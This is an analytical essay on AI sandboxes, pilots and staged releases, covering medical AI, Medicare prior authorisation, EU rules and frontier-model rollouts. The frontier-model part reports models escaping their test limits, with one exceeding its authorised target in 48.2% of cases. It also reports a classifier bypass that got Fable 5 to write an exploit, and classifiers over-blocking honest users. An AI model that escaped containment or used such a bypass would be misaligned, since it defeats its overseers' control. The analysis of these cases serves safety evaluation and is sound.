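The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* states that participants ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. The MHRA helped shape the questions and advised on methods. It also hired a research agency, Woodnewton, to evaluate the programme through interviews, surveys and observation. People involved were very satisfied with the discussions but wanted them to lead to clearer guidance, and technical experts thought tests should last six to twelve months. The evaluation assessed the sandbox as a service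 to its users. It did not compare participants with similar developers outside the Airlock or measure whether the programme had made patients safer.

The Airlock publishes a lot, including faults in named products. It has no decision rule for those products, because its purpose is to examine the regulations.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's scheme goes much further by letting an AI system take part in treating patients. Since January 2026, an AI made by the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests there. The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the software checks the patient's identity and prescription records. It asks about side effects, other medicines and recent tests, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*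 (2026) puts the number of permitted drugs at 192, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says officials have since removed one.

Normally, only a licensed professional may authorise a prescription renewal. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for letting its AI authorise renewals. The division also waived some rules for clinicians who are listed as the prescriber on these renewals but don't deal with the patient. Patients can still sue. Doctors' checks on the AI's renewals become less strict in three phases.

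| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Approvals by the AI, agreement by doctors, successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Requests by patients or pharmacists for a doctor |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, speed |

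The agreement names these measures but sets no pass marks. It doesn't specify, for instance, how often doctors must agree with the AI before they stop checking renewals in advance. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, but it hasn't said what would lead it to do so. The plan may also have changed. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported, seven months into the trial, that doctors would check only 10% of cases in phase two. That would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients without the review that the agreement promised.

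TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives results from the first five months, when the trial was still in phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals overcautious.

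A second doctor then reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reported that 97% of renewals had approval from at least one of the two doctors. So of every 100 recommendations, the first doctor questioned nine, the second approved about six of those, and neither approved the other three. Reviewing only the questioned cases can only raise the approval rate. A fairer check would also give the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved.

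Even complete agreement between the AI and the reviewing doctors would be weak evidence of safety. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask a patient about dizziness, the doctor probably wouldn't know about it. According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but two doctors who read the same incomplete history can both be wrong.

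About three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is an encouraging result for the AI and doctor working together, but it shows much less about the AI alone, because in phase one a doctor can stop a dangerous renewal before the patient gets the medicine.

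Once doctors check only a sample, they may be slow to notice rare mistakes. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A doctor who reviews 5% of them has only a 40% chance of seeing any of that month's ten dangerous renewals. Pharmacists and patients might catch some of the others. The agreement also requires Doctronic to report any harm it learns of, but a patient who becomes ill may never connect the illness with the renewal.

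The trial has no comparison group, although it could have had one cheaply. Independent doctors could review the AI's renewals mixed with renewals by ordinary clinics, without knowing which were which. To measure the benefit, Doctronic could offer the service to a randomly chosen half of those who ask for it and leave the others to their usual doctor. Pharmacy records would then show whether the first group spent fewer days without medicine. The same trial could check the worry in *Utah's Experiment* that patients will miss other care, because doctors often use an expiring prescription to bring them in for a check-up. Three months in, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits and had agreed with Doctronic to collect safety data first.

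Utah's medical licensing board learned of the scheme only after it had begun, and in April asked the state to suspend it. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and to keep doctors in charge. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. It has also asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. If each proposal specifies what to measure but not what result would count as success, officials will have to decide that after they have seen the results.

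### Prior authorisation in Medicare

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, is testing AI in six states, which can be compared with the states outside the test. Since January 2026, technology companies in the six states have used AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. The American College of Radiology lists the states as Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and says the test, known as WISeR, will run until 2031. It covered 13 services at launch. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment (prior authorisation) or face a review before Medicare pays them. A clinician must review every refusal.

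Patients in the other 44 states can serve as the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* analysed Medicare claims from 2019 to 2025 in the six states, so the necessary records exist. KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year. In the version that InsuranceNewsNet republished, it explained that most of the spending is on skin substitutes, which cover wounds, and that most of the growth comes from rising prices, which prior authorisation doesn't directly affect. If Medicare changed those prices nationally, spending would change more in states that use more skin substitutes, and a careless comparison could attribute that difference to the AI.

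The comparison also tests several things at once. Unlike the other states, the six have a new approval step, AI to help carry it out, and private companies that earn more when Medicare spends less. Any of these could cause a fall in treatments. To measure the AI's effect, Medicare would need some places where people run the same approval process under the same payment terms without AI.

Researchers would then have to decide whether a fall in the use of a procedure was good. Suppose the use of a back pain procedure drops by 15% in the six states relative to the rest. The scheme may have prevented needless operations, or left people in pain. Claims data would show the savings quickly, but to tell which had happened, researchers would need to interview patients who were refused, or at least count their later emergency visits.

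The main published evidence so far concerns delays and refusals. EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for the government's records of the scheme and released about 1,000 pages. Companies were supposed to answer requests within 72 hours but often didn't, and one request waited 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one refused more than it approved. Doctors described patients in severe pain whose treatment was delayed. BHM Healthcare Solutions' *Early WISeR Model Data Shows Rising Delays in Medicare Prior Authorization* summarises hospital figures given to Congress that also showed longer waits.

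EFF opposes much of the scheme, and hospitals lose money when Medicare refuses to pay, so both have reasons to stress the failures. But the government's own status reports show the delays, which makes them hard to dismiss. The refusals are harder to interpret, because the scheme is meant to find unnecessary treatment and 20,000 refusals could be too many or too few.

A stronger objection is that the payment terms may shape the trial's results as much as the AI does. Companies earn money from requests they refuse, unless the patient or doctor wins an appeal, and according to EFF a poor quality score cuts their payment by only 5–10%. Suppose a company raises its paid refusals by 20% by turning down borderline cases, and loses 10% of its payment for poor quality. It still earns 8% more than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08).

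One company's late start could weaken the comparison too. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, which handles Ohio, told officials that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. To the extent that it did, Ohio's early figures reflect a state without AI review, and averaging them with the other five states' figures would understate the effect.

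Medicare has the clearest decision rule of any scheme here. The law behind such tests allows national expansion only if it is expected to cut spending without making care worse, or to improve care without raising spending. Officials can still plan ahead. In June 2025, before the test began, a planning document listed air ambulances and cancer treatment among services they might add. The test could also end early for reasons unrelated to its results. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* describes a possible repeal after a finding by the GAO, the audit office of Congress.

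### Testing rules in the European Union and Vietnam

Article 57 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires each member state to have at least one sandbox. A firm and a national authority agree a plan, and the authority supervises the test and can stop it. Afterwards the firm receives a report that it can use as evidence when it seeks approval. The report becomes public only if the firm and the authority both agree, so the firm can keep an unfavourable one private. A firm that follows the plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, but it must still pay for any damage it causes.

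Article 60 allows tests on real people outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, it covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. A national authority must approve the plan, participants must normally consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. These conditions limit harm well, but neither article requires a comparison group. A recruitment tool could complete the process without anyone learning whether it chose better candidates than the employer's usual method.

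The Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the new deadlines.

| Requirement | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one working sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
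| Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Countries now have until next August to open their first sandbox, four months before the rules for recruitment and credit scoring begin to apply. If a country waits until then, firms will have little time to enter, run a useful test and change their products. Some countries moved much earlier, including Spain, which set up a sandbox by royal decree in 2023.

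The Omnibus also allows the EU's AI Office to run a sandbox for the whole Union, as the law firm CMS notes. ACT, an industry group that lobbied for some of the changes, welcomes priority access for small firms and wider testing outside sandboxes in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026). ACT says the wider testing includes Annex III systems, but Article 60 already covered those, so the change probably matters more for AI built into products. The new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

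Under Vietnam's Decree 142, in force since May 2026, each firm's certificate states where it may test, for how long and on what scale, Việt Nam News reported. The certificate also lists the circumstances in which officials can suspend or end the test. Firms may get relief from some legal requirements and liability, but only if they stay within these limits.

Under the Vietnamese rule, the certificate gives no right to deploy the system after the test, so withdrawal is the default and the firm has to argue for wider use. This is useful because in many pilots the product stays in place by default, and an official who wants to remove it has to take it away from people who have come to rely on it. The rule would be even stronger if the certificate also listed the results that would justify wider use and required data from similar places without the system.

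### What studies of financial sandboxes measure

Finance has more experience with sandboxes than any other sector. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and dozens of countries followed. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements studied the British scheme and found that firms raised more money after entering and were more likely to survive. Because firms joined in successive groups, the economists could separate the effect of the sandbox from industry trends.

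Measuring firms' survival and funding is a reasonable way to find out whether a sandbox helps them, but it reveals little about their customers. Suppose two lending apps leave a sandbox, identical except that one charges £5 for a late payment and the other £25. The second earns more from every customer who falls behind, so it is more likely to survive and attract investors, and would therefore count as the greater success by these measures.

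Acceptance into a sandbox can help a firm raise money even if its product doesn't improve. Investors may take it as a sign that the regulator approves, or expect fewer legal problems. To measure how much a lending app benefits borrowers, a study would have to compare their fees, missed payments and debts with those of similar people who couldn't use the app. Firms hold most of this information and have little reason to publish it, but a regulator could require them to share it as a condition of entry.

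### What regulators learn about harm

Defenders of sandboxes reply that their purpose is to teach officials how a new technology works and to show where the rules are unclear, and that other studies can measure the technology's effects on the public. The Airlock supports this defence. Participants complained that UK law had no formal way to approve a planned series of updates to medical AI in advance. The government published draft regulations with such a procedure while the MHRA was still writing its report. The Airlock may not have caused the change, but officials had by then worked through detailed update plans for real products.

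A single case can show that a rule has a gap. TORTUS's drift beyond its stated purpose showed, without a control group, that a regulator can't rely on a developer's description of what its product does. But a handful of case studies can't show how often such drift harms patients, or whether harm would be less frequent if doctors wrote their own notes.

The defence is also weaker for Utah. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a reply to the licensing board, described each agreement as "a controlled test to assess safety and governance practices" and said that the state must judge whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve the waiver. Because the scheme claims to test safety, it needs evidence about safety. The economic models that favour testing before approval likewise assume that the regulator learns something about harm from the test.

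Changing a rule based on a sandbox trial can put far more people at risk than the trial did, because the new rule applies to every product of that kind. In one Airlock workshop, the developer of DeepX AI, which helps to decide which skin lesions need urgent attention, explored whether an approved plan could let doctors gradually stop confirming its results. The MHRA concluded that such a change can alter a device's risks even if the software stays the same. Officials can use that finding to decide what to examine in the next application. Before they allow the change for every skin-cancer tool, they would still need to compare missed cancers at clinics where doctors have stopped checking results with those at clinics where doctors still check them.

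## Limited releases of frontier models

A regulator that approves a tool for checking skin lesions knows what doctors will use it for, but the most capable AI models aren't limited to one use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a broad range of distinct tasks. A company that releases such a model for tutoring has therefore also released it for programming and medical advice.

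It is also hard to remove one ability from a model and leave the rest. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, to its general ability to understand and change complex software. A developer that wanted to permit software engineering but not hacking would have to separate two uses of the same ability. Developers therefore limit who can use a model, or what it will do for its users.

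### Limiting users and functions

The strictest method gives the model only to people the developer has vetted. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant could strengthen other people's security. Nobody else can use the model at all, even for a harmless task such as translation.

A developer can also release a weaker version. This reduces the danger, but it makes the model worse at poems and propaganda alike.

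The third method is refusal by topic. Separate programs called classifiers check for requests about subjects such as hacking or biological weapons, and stop the main model from answering them. The model answers other requests at full strength. But an attacker and a defender may both ask where a program's weak points are, so developers block many harmless requests to be safe. Anthropic reported that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a public model released in June 2026, were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Suppose the true figure is 4%, and one session in 10,000 is a real attack. Out of 10,000 sessions, the classifiers would interrupt 400, at least 399 of them from honest users. That may be justified if they stop an attack that would have shut down a hospital.

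### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI used the second method for its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe the four-stage release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

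Between stages, OpenAI and four outside partners studied the larger versions. Researchers at Cornell University showed people GPT-2 news stories that they had picked for readability. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions credible around 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. Text from larger versions was also harder to detect. A simple program could tell the smallest version's text from human writing 88% of the time and the largest version's 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A more elaborate detector was right about 95% of the time on the largest version's text.

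OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing the idea, mostly with little technical understanding, but nobody carrying it out. Solaiman and colleagues gave this "minimal evidence of misuse" as one reason for releasing the larger versions, along with the many beneficial uses they had seen, such as completing code and correcting grammar. The evidence on misuse was weak. They acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, are hard to observe. The public also had only the smaller versions at first, so the lack of observed misuse that spring revealed little about what people would do with a version that wrote more convincingly.

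The Cornell study compared readers' ratings of several versions of GPT-2 and real articles, but the release as a whole had no reliable comparison group, because anyone could download each version. OpenAI had named the harms it feared and said that examples of misuse would affect its timing, but not how much misuse would stop the schedule. More credible and less detectable text could have been grounds for holding back the last version. OpenAI also had reasons to release it, because the step from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion improved credibility less than the step before it, and a group of students had already published a similar model. Because OpenAI set no rule beforehand, it is hard to tell what finding would have changed the decision.

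*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) calls the staged release an experiment that OpenAI hoped would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to vetted users. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Both groups were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, promised a public report within 90 days, and said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available.

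After about six weeks, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It gave the most detail on its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by independent security firms | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
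| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The reported flaws include some that only the model had rated as serious. Even so, the table shows that people were much slower to check and repair flaws than the model was to find them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic changed the programme in response to the results. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them. It also added about 150 organisations, many from industries such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered.

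An engineer can confirm that a flaw is real by reproducing it, but measuring what restricted access to Mythos Preview added requires a comparison group. The closest comparison in Anthropic's report comes from Mozilla, which used the model to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. But the two versions contain different code, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time. Running both models on the same code with the same budget would isolate the model's contribution.

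The programme did not necessarily make software safer, since a flood of reported flaws could also delay urgent repairs. Three security organisations expected attackers using AI to overwhelm defenders in the near term, according to a joint report cited by CyberScoop. Anthropic could have tested the programme's effect when expanding it. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. If more of them qualified than Anthropic could admit at once, it could have chosen at random among those of similar importance, then compared how many serious flaws the admitted and waiting groups fixed over the next three months. Those still waiting would have used other AI tools, so the comparison would have measured the benefit of Mythos Preview over those already on sale.

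### Fable 5's release and suspension

Anthropic had said that a general release of models this capable would have to wait for safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had them yet. On 9 June it released Fable 5, whose safeguards it now considered strong enough. It gave Glasswing partners the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 uses classifiers to detect requests about hacking, and most requests about biology and chemistry, and redirect them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

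The wider release therefore came nine weeks after Glasswing began, before the 90 days for the public report had passed. It depended mainly on tests of the safeguards. Outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. They found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident" in the safeguards. Confidence in the safeguards is a condition for release, but without a stated pass mark, the developer decides when it has been met.

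Glasswing could do little to inform this decision. Its partners were using Mythos Preview for work that the public version would block, so their results showed how useful the model was to defenders but not whether the new classifiers would stop a criminal. Anthropic's plan in April to introduce the safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first was a better way to test them, because a failure would do less harm.

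On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to end all foreign nationals' access to both versions. Anthropic could not check nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. When Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit.

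This comparison was useful because a bypass matters only so far as it gives attackers something they could not already get. If Anthropic is right, the suspension denied attackers very little. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and officials who had just learned of the bypass could not be sure it was minor. The suspension was also reversible. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of attempts but interrupted ordinary programming more often.

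Neither side had a published rule for when to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the order gave no specific details of the concern, and argued that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later proposed scoring each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A scale like this would become a decision rule if it also set the score at which access must end.

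Anthropic has continued to widen access in steps. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* describes an expansion in August. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability, which it calls "Critical". A model meets it if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the company delayed the release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold,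 which under its rules calls for stronger safeguards before release.

When Astra came out on 3 September, different groups of users got different functions. The standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing code to prove that a flaw is exploitable, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, can use Astra for common defensive work. Only a small group of testers received the full hacking abilities.

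Of the three releases, Astra's came closest to having a decision rule, because OpenAI had defined the threshold beforehand and crossing it changed what the company did. But the evidence that the model had crossed it came from laboratory tests, before any limited release. The threshold doesn't specify what the testers would have to find before OpenAI gives others the same abilities or takes them back. The first stage of the general release was also short. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying users would follow "in the coming days". A few days are enough to catch a crash or a pricing error, but not to learn whether defenders are fixing flaws faster.

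A trial may have to contain the model as well as restrict who can use it. In 2026 several models under test reached computer systems outside the test, so organisers cannot assume that a model will stay within a trial's limits. After one of these incidents, at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Fast Company Middle East reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48.2% of cases, while Astra never did. Comparing two models on the same tasks is sound, but a developer that designs a test around a known failure may fix that failure and miss a related one.

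### Learning from everyone or from a few

OpenAI calls its usual approach iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public and using what happens with each to improve the next. Its GPT-2 report already described using findings from smaller models to guide decisions about larger ones, and OpenAI later took the same approach with ChatGPT. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes the strongest argument for doing this, which is that people use and misuse a product in many more settings than its developer could test or imagine. Wide release also spreads the benefits and gives schools and employers a reason to prepare for stronger models.

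Vetted defenders cannot supply this information. Glasswing's members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and most were large organisations whose software many others rely on. These members are unlikely to jailbreak the model, copy its answers into homework or trust it with a medical decision. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model of limited testing, a small test is worthwhile because the first users reveal a lot relative to their number. If a developer chooses those users for being trustworthy, they may reveal very little about misuse relative to their number.

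There are still reasons not to give everyone the model at once. Suppose one member of the public in 100,000 would use it to attempt a serious attack. A group of 10,000 people chosen at random would probably include no such person, and vetting would lower the chance further. Among 100 million users there would be about 1,000. A release to a million ordinary users would include about ten, a hundredth as many but perhaps enough to show how well the safeguards work. A wide release gives the developer more information, but only after the harm has begun, and a successful attacker may leave no sign that the developer can recognise.

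The Amazon bypass supports both sides. It became known only after the public release, and Anthropic fixed it within weeks. But expert researchers, rather than ordinary users, found it, so a longer trial that gave the public version to more such experts might also have uncovered it.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access. This could bring in users the developer would not have thought of, and would reassure outside auditors that they won't lose access for publishing unflattering results. The third party could also choose some users at random and have similar people wait, which would provide the missing comparison group for measuring effects on schoolwork or jobs. It would still have to vet people for access to hacking tools, so that part of the trial would never represent the public.

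### When anyone can download the model

Each of these controls depends on the developer running the model on its own computers. Because users had no copies of Fable 5, Anthropic could suspend it for everyone, add a classifier and switch it back on. If a developer publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, anyone with suitable computers can run a private copy. The developer can no longer see how people use it, move them to a different tier or withdraw it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

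Staging has to happen before the weights are public, because the developer has little control afterwards. OpenAI could withhold larger versions of GPT-2 but could not recall those it had released, and Solaiman and colleagues recognised that motivated people could use what it had already published to build the withheld versions themselves.

A developer can also lose control of a model earlier than it planned. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to selected researchers, and Seger and colleagues report that they leaked within about a week. A plan to study the first users for six months is of little use if they can copy the model within two weeks. Letting them use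 it only through the developer's servers removes the easiest way to copy it.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it closely and lets people adapt it to languages and needs that its developer neglected. But a trial of the hosted version, with its refusals in place, does not test what the public will receive. Before publishing, a developer should also test deliberately altered copies. One of OpenAI's partners, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, did this with GPT-2. It retrained the model on four sets of extremist writing and found that the altered versions could produce text consistent with each ideology. Such findings are most useful while the developer can still decide not to publish.

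## Consent, fairness and what surveys show

Companies lobbied for early access to Mythos Preview, but many people affected by a limited deployment never asked to be part of it. In 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. People who distrust driverless taxis can choose another cab, but they still have to share the city's roads with them. Pupils and benefit claimants often have just as little choice about the AI their school or agency adopts. A trial also raises a question of fairness, because it gives some people a benefit or a risk that others in the same position don't get.

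### Why individual consent is not enough

Medical researchers rely mainly on asking each participant for informed consent. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that this rarely works for new technology. Nobody can list everyone whom a driverless taxi might hit. Even if someone could, requiring everyone's consent would let one person veto the service, however much good it did. The company also couldn't explain exactly what people were agreeing to, since some risks are unknown until the cars are on the road. In a medical trial, by contrast, each patient usually bears the risk of their own treatment, and doctors know at least what kinds of harm to expect.

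Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as an experiment on society, proposed that a group of people with similar interests and exposure could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that if the group must be unanimous, each member still has a veto, and that if a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the outvoted members have consented. He would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body, and add protections for people the majority might sacrifice.

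His full list has 16 conditions. He based them on four principles of medical ethics, after checking how three codes for research on people apply those principles. The table applies his conditions to driverless taxis in American cities.

| Principle | Condition | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | No other reasonable way to learn the risks and benefits | Test-driving alone could not show how often the cars would kill |
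| | Monitoring that respects privacy | Waymo publishes its mileage, but Cruise did not |
| | Ability and willingness to change or stop | California suspended Cruise about three weeks after the collision |
| | Risks contained as far as is reasonable | Cruise's first paid service had limits on streets, hours, speed and weather |
| | Deliberate, gradual growth | Cruise could charge for rides throughout San Francisco 14 months later |
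| | Flexibility, with no lock-in | People still had other ways to travel |
| | No loss of resilience | The fire department complained that the cars got in its way |
| Doing good | Reasonable to expect social benefits | Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers |
| | Clear responsibilities | Two state agencies and a federal one share them |
| Respecting autonomy | People are informed | Riders choose the service, but people nearby may know little about it |
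| | Democratically legitimate approval | State agencies gave it |
| | People can influence the experiment | San Francisco's fire department objected, but the state decided |
| | People can withdraw | Riders can, but pedestrians can't |
| Justice | Vulnerable people are left out, protected or gain most | Waymo refused to suspend service in Texas school districts |
| | Hazards and benefits fairly shared | Pedestrians face a risk without getting a ride, though Waymo's cars injure fewer of them than human drivers do |
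| | Harm is reversible, or else compensated | Nobody can reverse a death, so the company must be able to pay |

The taxis do best on containing harm and worst on the autonomy of people outside the car. Because pedestrians can't withdraw, the other protections matter more, especially those for children near school buses. Employees can be in a similar position, since avoiding an employer's AI system may mean quitting. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* uses van de Poel's framework to judge such systems.

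Van de Poel does not require a comparison group. The medical codes require sound scientific methods, but he replaces that requirement with a clear division of responsibilities, because a new technology in society has no single scientist in charge. He expects people to learn by trial and error. That is too lenient where a comparison is practical, because an agency that tries a tool on thousands of claimants and never finds out whether it harmed them has exposed them to risk for very little gain.

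### Who goes first

*Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists six ethical problems with development trials, one of which is that randomisation treats equal people unequally. Any rollout that reaches people at different times has the same problem. If trainers can visit only ten of 40 schools this year, the other 30 will have to wait however the ministry picks the ten. A lottery at least gives every school the same chance, whereas first come, first served favours schools whose heads follow the news. If the ministry could reach every school at once, only real doubt about the benefit would justify making some wait.

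Going first isn't always an advantage. In the Turkish maths trial, pupils did worse in the exam after practising with the ordinary chatbot. If the school had tried to be fair by giving the chatbot to its poorest pupils first, those pupils would have done worse in the exam.

The Helsinki Declaration, one of the codes van de Poel examined, has two rules that would make an AI trial fairer. Researchers should test a new treatment against the best proven one, and participants should have access to a treatment that works after the trial. In a school trial of a chatbot, pupils without it would keep the best help already available, and would get the chatbot later if it proved better.

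### Releasing a system to everyone

The usual reply to ethical objections is that releasing a system to everyone is also an experiment, but without a comparison group. *Terracotta*, which describes software for classroom research, makes this argument about teaching. A teacher who tries a new method on a whole class exposes pupils to the same risk of worse teaching as a controlled trial would, but she can't tell whether good results came from the method or from an unusually able class.

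In a larger invented example, an agency pays benefits to a million people a year and wrongly stops 1% of the payments. A new AI checking tool would raise that to 1.5%. If the agency uses the tool for everyone, 5,000 more people a year lose money they are owed, and officials can easily blame the rise on a difficult year. If it instead picks 20,000 people at random and uses the tool for half of them, about 50 more people lose money, and the agency has nearly a 90% chance of detecting the rise.

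Not everyone accepts the word "experiment" for an ordinary launch. According to *Editors' Overview*, an introduction to a collection of papers on the subject, the philosopher Hansson wants to keep experiments in the scientific sense separate from mere observation. The distinction is useful because it stops a company from claiming scientific merit for a product launch. But the ethical argument doesn't depend on the word, since a faulty tool does the same damage whether or not anyone is measuring it. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, gives a practical reason to keep the word: people expect to be able to call off an experiment.

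The argument works only if the AI would otherwise be released to everyone. Without Utah's waiver, Doctronic's AI could not have renewed prescriptions there, so the alternative to that trial was no AI renewals. The organisers of such a trial have to justify exposing anyone to the AI.

Some trials need more justification than the rollout they would replace. A trial may withhold a tool already known to work, as when a clinic switches off good colonoscopy software on random days. It may also leave to chance something people want to choose for themselves. In one breast cancer trial, chance decided whether women lost the whole breast or only the tumour. A woman could reasonably refuse to take part, even if nobody knew which operation was better. A patient may similarly object to a lottery between a human therapist and a chatbot. Extra interviews or recordings made only for research also need separate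 justification. A trial without such features should need less justification than a rollout, because it exposes fewer people and someone learns from it.

### Do people object to experiments?

Many people don't see it that way. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants, mostly Americans recruited online. Each participant read about one decision, which was to adopt policy A for everyone, adopt policy B for everyone, or assign people to A or B at random. They then rated how appropriate the decision was from 1 to 5.

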